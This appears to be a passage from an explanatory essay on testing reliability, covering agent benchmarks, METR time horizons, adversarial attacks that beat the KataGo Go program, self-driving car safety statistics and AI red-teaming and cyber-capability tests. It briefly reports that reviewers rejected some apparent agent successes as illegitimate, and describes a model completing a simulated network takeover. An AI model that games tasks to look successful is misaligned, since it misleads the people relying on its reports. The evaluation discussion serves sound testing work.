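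Even twenty successes in twenty runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14% on that task. But pass^20 can also penalise agents for failures they didn't cause. Li and colleagues counted technical errors as failures. If such errors made 1% of runs fail, a perfect agent would have a pass^20 of only 82%.

The simulated customers also made mistakes. Two language models reviewed 19,390 of the customers' replies and flagged 6.3% as containing an unsupported or contradictory claim. Human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they checked, so the true share may be closer to 3%. Still, when a simulated customer invents a fact in one run and not in the next, the agent's results can vary for reasons unrelated to the agent.

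Li and colleagues also showed why reading the agent's last message isn't enough to tell whether it succeeded. In 85% of the failed runs, the agent ended the conversation normally, as if it had finished the job. In 81%, it had also changed something in the company's records. A user who saw only the conversation could easily have mistaken most of these failures for successes.

Raghavendra and colleagues found a similar gap in programming. *SWE Atlas* has 284 tasks, in which agents answer questions about a large program, write tests for it or reorganise its code. GPT-5.4, using OpenAI's own coding software, succeeded in 43.5% of its runs and completed 29.2% of the tasks in all three runs. With only a command line, it succeeded in 38.0% of its runs but still completed 28.9% of the tasks every time. OpenAI's software therefore seems to have helped mainly on tasks that the agent completed in some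 runs but not others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 31.6% of its runs and completed only 14.4% of the tasks every time. Some of this inconsistency may come from the language model that helps with the scoring, because an attempt can fail if that model judges a single requirement unmet.

These figures can't be compared directly with those from Thinkingbox, where an agent had to succeed twenty times instead of three.

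As with the puzzle about Alice's brother, more runs don't make up for having few tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* includes a simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Treating the 400 runs as independent gave the average a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The correct figure was 7.3 points, because extra runs of the same tasks provide no evidence about tasks outside the test.

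### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reports how long a task can be before a model's average success rate drops to a chosen threshold. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes.

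METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how this works:

1. Professionals complete the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length.
2. The model attempts each task six times. In an earlier version there were about eight attempts, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.
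3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is shaped like an S, to predict the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

If *H* is the 50% horizon and *b* describes how steep the curve is, the predicted chance of success on a task of length *t* is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*b*).

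The model's success rate is 50% when *t* = *H*. It is 80% when (*t*/*H*)^*b* = 1/4, so the 80% horizon is *H* divided by 4^(1/*b*). The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons therefore depends only on *b*, which sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

The gap between a model's 50% and 80% time horizons can be large. In late 2025, METR first estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes for 50% and 32 minutes for 80%, a factor of five. Its first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 were 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes, a factor of almost eleven. Claude Opus 4.5 was therefore well ahead at 50% but slightly behind at 80%. METR has since enlarged its set of tasks and corrected a mistake in the fitting, so its current figures differ.

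The next table applies the formula to an imaginary model with a 50% horizon of two hours.

| Required success rate | Horizon if the 80% figure is a fifth of the 50% figure | Horizon if it is a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 80% | 24 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 99% | 35 seconds | 3.5 seconds |

### Is 50% too low?

Critics object that a headline such as "AI can now do two-hour tasks" makes an agent that fails half the time sound reliable. A 50% horizon would be of little use to the trader whose company needed date ranges to be right 99% of the time. By the formula, a model with a two-hour horizon might meet his standard only on tasks that take a person a few seconds.

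A 50% horizon also doesn't show whether the model is consistent. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, it would have solved only 1.6% of them six times out of six. Both patterns fit the same horizon, but the first is far more useful to someone who can learn which tasks are safe to hand over. An 80% horizon has the same limitation because it requires a higher average success rate, not success on every repeat.

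METR does not report a 99% horizon mainly because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, which are harder to design and harder to get reliable human times for. METR runs a model about 1,000 times in total, with six runs per task, so it uses fewer than 200 tasks of all lengths. By the rule of three, supporting a 99% success rate at a given length would take about 300 different tasks of similar length with no failures.

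Broken tasks would also affect a 99% horizon much more than a 50% horizon. If faulty scoring made 2% of the tasks impossible, a perfect model would succeed 98% of the time and so would have no 99% horizon, while its 50% horizon would hardly change. Given the audits of SWE-bench, 2% looks like a modest assumption.

These are good reasons to estimate the 50% figure first, but it still doesn't measure reliability. The figure fits better with METR's interest in what models might be capable of, and for a dangerous ability even one success may be enough.

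METR also argues that the choice of threshold makes little difference to the trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and it expects the same at higher thresholds. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a page of commentary, infers that the 80% horizon is a roughly constant fraction of the 50% horizon. The late 2025 estimates show that this doesn't hold for every model, though it may be true of the overall trend. Metavert quotes a recent rate from METR at which horizons double every 129 days. At that rate, models reach a given horizon at 80% about ten months after they reach it at 50% if the fraction is one fifth, or about 14 months after if it is one tenth.

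METR has few comparable figures for the newest models. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Metavert says that METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol gives no 80% figure, and that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours because the agent had not achieved them legitimately. Correcting the fitting mistake in March 2026 lowered the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12.

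## Go programs that beat experts and lose to a weak opponent

The tasks in a benchmark stay the same however an agent performs, but an opponent in a board game can look for positions that a program misjudges and steer every game towards them. Researchers trained an opponent to do this to KataGo, a very strong Go program. The opponent beat KataGo almost every time but lost to a beginner.

### Why people called KataGo superhuman

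In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Everyone then agreed that the era of human dominance was over, according to the blog post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo is a later, open-source program that learned mainly by playing tens of millions of games against itself. Before each move it searches possible continuations. Programmers measure this search in "visits", and KataGo generally plays better with more visits.

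Much of the evidence for KataGo's strength is indirect. Another program, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals, and KataGo later did better than ELF OpenGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates from such comparisons that KataGo surpasses the best humans once it uses more than about 128 visits per move. At 512 visits, KataGo's estimated rating is over 600 points above the top-ranked player's, so it should win about 97% of games against that player.

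Wang and colleagues point out that a program that wins 20 games in a row could still have a loss rate of up to 17% against such opponents. This figure comes from a slightly more cautious calculation than the rule of three. The estimate also assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C.

### An opponent trained to beat one program

Wang and colleagues had their program, the attacker, play about a million games against copies of KataGo that did not learn from the games. The attacker learned only from its own moves, and when it looked ahead it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It first played early, weak versions. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers moved it to a stronger version or one with more search. Training took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

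An earlier attacker used a simpler trick. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass when ending the game meant losing it. Some Go players dismissed the result as a quirk of the rules, according to *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* (2023), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing too early. The earlier attacker lost all 1,000 games against the corrected version, so the researchers trained a new attacker. The table shows its results against the original KataGo.

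| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The last figure is uncertain, since 50 games are consistent with a rate anywhere from about 58% to 84%. But ten million visits can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, so more search is not a practical fix. When the researchers took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and gave it a billion, it still chose a losing move in all five.

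The attacker wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, and then surrounding the ring. Someone who has played for only a few months might see the danger and save the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the attacker captures the ring.

The attacker is weak against people. It played more than 2,300 games on KGS, a public Go server, and ranked at about the level of a novice. One of the researchers, himself a novice, also beat it. According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, this test was imperfect because the attacker was predicting his moves as if he were KataGo. Still, the results form a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors: KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and a novice beats the attacker. A rating can't represent this because it puts all players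 in a single order.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, learned the strategy by studying the attacker's games. Without help from a computer, he won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that someone else was running on KGS. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a professional would almost never lose to anyone. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits. Other people have since used the same idea against several other programs.

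### Three attempts at a repair

David Wu, who created KataGo, responded quickly. From December 2022, he started about one in 1,250 of KataGo's self-play games from a position with such a ring. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games against a version with moderate search. After more training, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, but its win rate against the 2022 version fell from 97% to 56%, so it seems to have specialised in the new version's mistakes.

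In a follow-up paper, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested Wu's defence and two others. They trained new attackers against each defended program, because a program that has learned to beat one attacker may still lose to another.

| Program | Defence | Attacker's win rate, 4,096 visits | Attacker's win rate, 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | practice on ring positions | 65% | 27% |
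| KataGo, May 2024 | the same, with more positions | 75% | 56% |
| Retrained KataGo | nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% |
| New program | a different kind of network | not reported | 78% |

Wu's defence also did not stop a different kind of attack. One attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits by getting it to give away two stones for no reason. This attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

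For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. The final KataGo beat all the earlier attackers but often lost to the ninth. Another attacker, which had never played against the intermediate versions, was trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence helped. But the retrained KataGo was also weaker in ordinary play, losing 66% of its games against the version it had started from.

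Wu suspected that KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, learns a local method of judging groups that fails on large rings. For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached roughly the level of the best humans but had the same weakness. They now suspect the training method, because a program that plays only against itself never faces an opponent that exploits the mistake.

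The win rates in the table also depend on how good each attacker was, so a better one might have won more often. KataGo didn't necessarily get worse between December 2023 and May 2024, because Tseng and colleagues used a different attacker against each version. The attackers for the first three rows used between 9% and 26% of the computing power that had gone into the program they beat. People may find the newer attacks harder to copy. One of them requires more precision as KataGo searches more, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, another page on the project's website.

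Tseng and colleagues had expected Go to be a favourable case for defence. The rules allow an attacker few options, the program is far stronger than people in ordinary play, and a beginner can learn to avoid the trap in minutes. They still think training against a large enough variety of attacks might work. But in their nine rounds, producing the attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defence. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a faster method, MADRID, that finds weaknesses in game-playing programs without training an attacker. The newest version of KataGo that Tseng and colleagues tested is from May 2024, so their results may not hold for current versions.

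### What "superhuman" was meant to predict

People disagree about whether to still call KataGo superhuman. The post that said there are probably no superhuman Go programs was originally titled *Go has been un-solved*, but its author renamed it after readers objected that "solved" already had another meaning in game theory. The author wanted a word for a quality that chess has and the video game StarCraft lacks, presumably that people can no longer hope to beat the best programs. On this view, a player that people can reliably beat by learning one strategy is not superhuman, however well it plays otherwise.

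Tseng and colleagues propose a more exact standard. A program is "human-robust" if there is no point in a game where having a person of ordinary skill take over for a few moves would consistently lead to a much better result. None of the defended programs meets this standard, because an amateur could avoid their losing moves practically every time.

The opposing view is that a player's strength is measured by its results against opponents in general. We would call a tennis player the best in the world if she beat nearly everyone, even if one otherwise mediocre opponent had found a way to beat her every time. Human players may also have flaws that nobody has searched for. Nobody has played Lee Sedol a million times with him forgetting each game, so we don't know whether a weak player could learn to beat him.

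People may have such flaws too. The attacker's losses to novices show only that people don't share KataGo's particular weakness. But a professional remembers his games, and after losing three large rings in a row he would probably start defending them. The KataGo in these experiments could not learn between games. Wu retrained it, but new attackers beat the retrained versions too.

Researchers and developers now qualify the word "superhuman". Adam Gleave, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that the team had started to say "typically superhuman". Wu calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average", but not in the worst cases.

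Which side is right depends on what people meant to predict when they called a program superhuman. Some meant that it would beat top professionals in an ordinary match. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* dates superhuman play from a match that AlphaGo won in May 2017, which fits this meaning. That prediction still looks good, as long as the professional plays ordinary Go.

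Others took it to mean that no person could win. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) quotes Lee Sedol describing Go programs as an "entity that cannot be defeated". Pelrine's victories refute this even if human players have flaws too, because the prediction was only that people would lose.

Players who study their games with KataGo rely on a third prediction, that it judges positions better than any person does. This is probably true of nearly all the positions they will ask about, but KataGo can badly misjudge positions that contain a large ring of stones.

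A program's overall loss rate also depends on its usage distribution, which here is the mix of opponents it faces, so the rate can change even when the program doesn't. Suppose KataGo loses one game in 1,000 to ordinary opponents and nine in ten to opponents who know the ring strategy. If one opponent in 1,000 knows the strategy, KataGo loses about 0.2% of its games. If a large prize for beating KataGo leads half of its opponents to learn the strategy, it loses about 45%.

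### Rare in ordinary games, available on demand

Professionals and amateurs had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring weakness before. A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* estimates that large, dangerous rings arise naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000. Even then, the opponent has to recognise the chance to capture the ring.

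Suppose one ordinary game in 1,000 contains such a ring, and KataGo loses half of those games because of it. A tester who watches 500 randomly chosen games then has a 78% chance of seeing no loss of this kind. A million random games would include about 500 such losses, but the tester would still have to notice what they had in common. KataGo's games against itself were even less likely to reveal the problem, because both sides misjudged the rings in the same way.

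The attacker needed about a million games to learn its strategy, but afterwards it could produce the failure in 97 out of 100 games at 4,096 visits, nearly 2,000 times the rate in the random games. Nobody had to repeat the search, because Pelrine learned the strategy from game records and other people copied it. The attacker also won 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without training against either.

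A low failure rate in random games is therefore a poor guide to games against someone who wants the program to fail.

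## Road tests of self-driving cars

Hardly anyone on an ordinary road is trying to make a self-driving car crash, so its failure rate in ordinary traffic is much more informative than KataGo's failure rate in ordinary games. But serious crashes are so rare that testers must either drive hundreds of millions of miles to observe them or stage dangerous situations and then adjust the results for how often those situations occur in ordinary traffic.

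### 275 million miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and crashes killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles.

The surgeons' rule of three gives the distance, with miles in place of patients. After *n* miles without a death, the upper limit on the death rate is 3/*n* per mile. To bring that limit down to the human rate, the cars have to drive

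*n* ≈ 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. If miles are independent, cars exactly as deadly as human drivers have only a 5% chance of doing so. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same test for injuries takes only 3.9 million miles, or two months.

A car that is safer than human drivers can easily fail this test. Kalra and Paddock also give a formula for tests in which some failures occur, and the table shows its results when the rule allows a few deaths. In every row, a car exactly as deadly as human drivers has a 5% chance of passing.

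| Deaths allowed | Miles needed | Chance of passing with half the human death rate | Chance of passing with a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 435 million | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 578 million | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 964 million | 57% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 1.56 billion | 77% | almost 100% |

Testers have to choose the mileage and the number of deaths allowed before the test starts. If they plan for 275 million miles with no deaths, but extend the test to 435 million whenever there is one death, a car as deadly as human drivers has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

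Small improvements take even longer to detect. If self-driving cars had a death rate 20% below that of human drivers, testers would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that the cars were safer. The same hundred cars would take some 500 years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish safety by test-driving alone before they sell the cars. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions, from RAND and two companies, rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection doesn't apply to the estimate of 275 million miles, which doesn't use the normal distribution.

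A bigger problem is that the calculation treats all miles as alike. Developers change the software and send the cars to new cities, so the early miles may be weak evidence about the current car. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, one participant agrees that the assumption is normally wrong but still finds the calculation useful, because a company that has too little evidence even when it counts every mile would certainly have too little if it left some out. The participant would rather ask how much the miles add to the evidence that developers had before the car went on the road, since nobody builds such a car without taking precautions.

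### Staging the danger and correcting for it

*Importance sampling* is a way to test mostly dangerous situations and still estimate how often a car would crash in ordinary use. It works as follows:

1. The testers estimate how often each situation occurs in ordinary driving. This is its natural frequency.
2. They choose a test frequency for each situation, and make it higher for the dangerous ones.
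3. They draw situations at random with these test frequencies and run the car in each.
4. They give each trial a weight, which is the natural frequency of its situation divided by the test frequency.
5. They add up the weights of the trials that ended in a crash, and divide by the number of all trials.

Suppose that on one trip in 10,000, another car suddenly cuts in at close range. The testers include this in half of their trials, and the car under test crashes in 10% of those. In 1,000 trials there are 500 with a cut-in and 50 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002, so cut-ins contribute

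50 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00001 crashes per trip,

or one crash in 100,000 trips. Direct multiplication gives the same result, since 10% of 0.0001 is 0.00001. To see 50 such crashes in ordinary driving, the testers would have needed about five million trips.

The method works because the testers know exactly how much they exaggerated the danger. They made cut-ins 5,000 times as common, so they count each crash as 1/5,000 of a crash. Humanity's Last Exam could not use this method, because it selected questions by whether models failed them, and the questions had no natural frequency. Wiesbrock points out that his two testers of the pet app could both have reached the correct 90.7% by weighting their results for cats and dogs.

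If *P* is the natural frequency of a situation and *q* its test frequency, the estimate from *n* trials is

crash rate ≈ (1/*n*) × (sum of *P*/*q* over the trials that ended in a crash).

This estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many repetitions of the test, as long as every situation that can lead to a crash has some chance of appearing in it.

### Teaching the traffic to be dangerous

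In real traffic, every nearby car can brake, accelerate or change lanes at any moment, so the possible situations don't fit in a short list. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, applied importance sampling to a simulated highway. They first used recordings of drivers in Michigan to estimate how often people make each of 33 manoeuvres in a given position: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 levels of braking and acceleration. To simulate natural traffic, they drew a manoeuvre for each car every second according to these frequencies.

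They then made the traffic adversarial:

1. Each second, a program estimates how likely each possible manoeuvre by each nearby car is to cause a crash with the car under test. It learned part of this by trial and error in simulation. It treats the tested car as a black box, so it predicts the car's reactions with a simple model of a driver.
2. The program multiplies this chance by the manoeuvre's natural frequency. The product is zero for harmless manoeuvres and for ones that nobody makes.
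3. The nearby car with the highest total becomes the adversary for that second. With a set probability, for example one half, it picks its manoeuvre in the natural way. Otherwise it favours the manoeuvres with the highest products. All other cars drive naturally.
4. The program records the weight of each altered choice and multiplies the weights together over the whole test.

The adversary sometimes behaves naturally, so every natural manoeuvre can still occur and the estimate stays unbiased. The program altered fewer than 2% of nearby cars' manoeuvres.

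Feng and colleagues tested two driving programs in natural and adversarial traffic, with 400 metres of highway per test, and counted the tests needed to reduce the margin of error to 30% of the estimated crash rate. The first program needed about 87,000 tests in adversarial traffic and 44 million in natural traffic, about 500 times as many. The second needed 23,000 in adversarial traffic and 141 million in natural traffic, about 6,000 times as many. The second program crashed once in 1.54 million miles of natural traffic, but it crashed in 4.6% of tests in adversarial traffic, about 285,000 times as often. After weighting, the rates of all five types of crash matched those in natural traffic, within the margin of error.

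Feng, Sun and colleagues later trained a neural network to choose the adversarial manoeuvres (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, 2023). A network learns little from uneventful driving, so they removed the moments without danger from its training data. In one demonstration, these made up 99.3% of all time steps. The network learned to cause crashes from the remaining steps, but it learned nothing when trained on all of them.

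To measure a crash rate, the researchers rewarded the network for making the estimate more precise rather than for causing as many crashes as possible. In one variant, they trained the network on traffic that it was already controlling. Crashes became much more frequent during training, so a tester who counted only the failures found would have preferred this variant. But the finished test underestimated the true crash rate, probably because the traffic had become good at causing some kinds of crash and hardly ever caused others.

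Feng and colleagues also tested a real car, a Lincoln running the open-source driving software Autoware. It drove on a four-kilometre highway track and on Mcity, an urban test track at the University of Michigan, while a simulator supplied virtual traffic. The estimates reached the 30% margin after 156 tests on the highway track and 117 at Mcity. Reaching it in natural traffic would have taken about 25 million and 21 million tests, respectively.

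Nobody could run 25 million tests on a track to check these two estimates, so the evidence that the method is unbiased comes from simulation. The researchers simulated 234 million tests in natural traffic and found the same crash rate as with their adversarial traffic. On longer simulated trips, the method reduced the number of tests by a smaller factor. For trips of 25 kilometres, about the length of an American commute, they needed 1,800 tests instead of 1.7 million.

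### Three ways the estimate can go wrong

The estimate is accurate only if the natural frequencies are right. If drivers cut in on one trip in 5,000 instead of one in 10,000, the estimate in the example above is half of what it should be, and more trials won't correct it. The 2021 study used only recordings made in daylight on dry highways, so its crash rates apply only to those conditions. The researchers say a complex environment would require millions of data points.

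Situations left out of a simulation don't affect the estimated crash rate. Both studies modelled other vehicles and the shape of the road but left out the weather. If a car's cameras fail to see a grey lorry in fog, the car will get the same estimated crash rate as one without this fault. Random driving on real roads doesn't have this weakness, because fog occurs there whether or not the testers thought of it, although they may have to drive a long way to meet it.

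A single crash with a large weight can also dominate the estimate. In the cut-in example, half of the 1,000 trials are ordinary trips, and each has a weight of about 2 because ordinary trips are about twice as common on the road as in the test. If the car also crashes on one ordinary trip in a million, the 500 ordinary trials will almost certainly not include such a crash, and the estimate will be about 9% too low. But if one does occur, it adds 2 / 1,000, or 0.002, to the estimate, which is 200 times as much as all 50 cut-in crashes together. The estimate is right on average, but any single test gives a figure that is slightly too low or, very rarely, far too high.

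The problem gets worse when each test contains many altered choices, because their weights multiply. If the adversary drives naturally half the time, a single choice can have a weight of at most 2, but ten together can reach 1,024. This is partly why Feng and colleagues altered so few manoeuvres.

### What driverless fleets have recorded

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their report, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, says its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

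This is almost exactly the distance in RAND's calculation, but it doesn't settle how Waymo's death rate compares with that of human drivers. At the average American rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance, and Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries. The comparison would also be loose, because RAND's rate covers all American roads and vehicles, while Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets.

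Injuries provide much better evidence. Waymo reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. This implies about 1,026 expected crashes and 185 actual ones. If the figure for human drivers is right, then allowing for chance, the true reduction is plausibly between about 79% and 85%. For crashes with a serious injury or death, Waymo reports 55 fewer, a reduction of 95%. This implies about 58 expected crashes and three actual ones. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

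One more crash with a minor injury would therefore leave the 82% figure unchanged after rounding, while one more serious crash would lower the 95% figure to 93%. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, so nobody has to decide whether a crash was the car's mistake before counting it.

The results have been fairly stable as the fleet has grown. In an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, Waymo found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and the latest figure is 93%. The later analysis includes the earlier miles, so the two are not independent.

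These are the company's own figures, although Quartz (2026) notes that the research has been peer-reviewed and that federal authorities receive the crash data. Quartz also reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped. The figures are a good guide to the risk of a Waymo ride in Phoenix, but not to the risk on a snowy mountain road. The human benchmark is also uncertain, because Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that a quarter of injuries and 60% of crashes may go unreported. A benchmark that leaves these out makes human drivers look safer than they are and understates the advantage of the driverless cars.

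### Lists of scenarios and safety cases

Regulators usually have to decide whether to approve a car before it has driven 270 million miles. They could write a list of scenarios and approve only cars that avoid a crash in every one. The list might include another car cutting in, a child running into the road and a lorry stopped around a bend.

This is an all-or-nothing rule, so the result depends on the number of runs. With 20 scenarios, a car that crashes in 5% of runs passes 36% of the time if it drives each scenario once, and 5% of the time if it drives each three times. One failed scenario blocks approval, even if the situation is rare on real roads. With importance sampling, the same crash would count only in proportion to how often the situation occurs on real roads.

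The list of scenarios also needs a rule for which crashes a car should be able to prevent, since no driver could avoid hitting a car that cuts in two metres ahead at high speed. The testers would have to draw the exact speeds and distances at random on the day, for the same reason that the image bet needed fresh prompts. Even then, they couldn't calculate a crash rate from a pass without knowing how often each scenario occurs, and a pass would provide no evidence about scenarios missing from the list.

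The newest international rules rely less on such lists. The UN's forum for vehicle regulation adopted its first rules for fully driverless cars on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must test their cars in simulation, on tracks and on real roads (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). They must also submit a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough to sell. The drafts relied more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring after sale than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to a March meeting report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, adds that the draft sets no single performance figure.

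Under rules like these, the manufacturer presumably has to explain or fix a failed scenario rather than face automatic rejection. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft guidance covers normal driving, critical situations and system failures, and provides for "reportable occurrences" after the car is on the road. A crash would then lead to a report and perhaps a revised safety case.

This approach lets a manufacturer combine importance sampling, track tests and fleet data, none of which is sufficient alone. But without a required number, two authorities could reach opposite decisions on the same evidence, as two judges of Imagen's llama did. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation, describes the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

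Regulators could add a numerical limit, at least on injuries, for cars that are already on the road. For example, a rule could allow at most five injuries in 13.7 million miles. If injuries occur independently, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 5% chance of passing, and a fleet that injures 82% fewer people would have about a 99% chance.

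## Safety tests that find no failure, and danger tests that need one success

A driverless fleet can injure a few people and still pass a threshold rule. People who test language models often want a stricter rule for the worst outcomes. A single harmful answer, such as help with a crime, can be enough to fail a model on a safety test. In tests for a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, one success is enough to show that the model has it.

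A model passes the harm test only if it answers safely in all k attempts, which has probability pass^k. It shows the dangerous ability if it succeeds in at least one of k attempts, which has probability pass@k. The reassuring result is no harmful answers in the first test and no successes in the second, and the same arithmetic applies to both.

### Three successes in ten attempts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A model has to complete 32 steps to take over the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on simulations of this kind. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* quotes the main result, that Anthropic's Claude Mythos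 Preview was the first model to complete the attack from start to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

A customer-service agent that succeeded three times in ten would be useless, but an attacker who can keep trying at that success rate has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Under a single-success rule, an older version that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer one that succeeds in 6 of 10 therefore get the same result. The difference between them is also weak evidence that the newer version is better. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, the newer one would have at least three more successes than the older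 one about one time in eight.

The number of attempts matters more when successes are rare. Suppose testers count a model as able to do something if any of 30 attempts succeeds. A model with a 10% success rate has a 96% chance of being counted as able, and one with a 1% success rate has a 26% chance. With only ten attempts, as in the image bet, the chances are 65% and 10%. Testers who report "no successes" should therefore also report how many attempts they made.

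A single-success rule is also sensitive to scoring mistakes. If the scoring program wrongly reports a success in 1% of failed attempts, a model with no ability at all has a 26% chance of at least one apparent success in 30 attempts. Testers can fix this with little work, because they only have to inspect the few attempts scored as successes.

A real success proves only that a model can do the task in the cases tested. AISI's simulated networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. The results therefore don't show that the model could take over a large network whose owners were watching for intruders.

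### 520 prompts and no harmful answers

*Red-teaming* means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. Developers often use a fixed list of prompts that ask for harmful help, and report how often the model complies. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a perfect result on such a list proves. One widely used list, AdvBench, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to them, the exact form of the 3/*n* bound puts the upper 95% limit on its failure rate at 0.57%, or about one in 174.

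A much lower failure rate can still cause a lot of harm. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would give about 1,000 harmful answers to a million such requests, but it has a 59% chance (0.999^520) of passing all 520 prompts in AdvBench. Kaur's figures for other failure rates and test sizes show how quickly the required number of prompts grows as failures become rarer.

| True failure rate | No failures in 520 prompts | In 2,100 | In 10,000 | In 100,000 |
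|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | 37% | almost 0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 questions. She concludes that current suites are good enough for common kinds of harm but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

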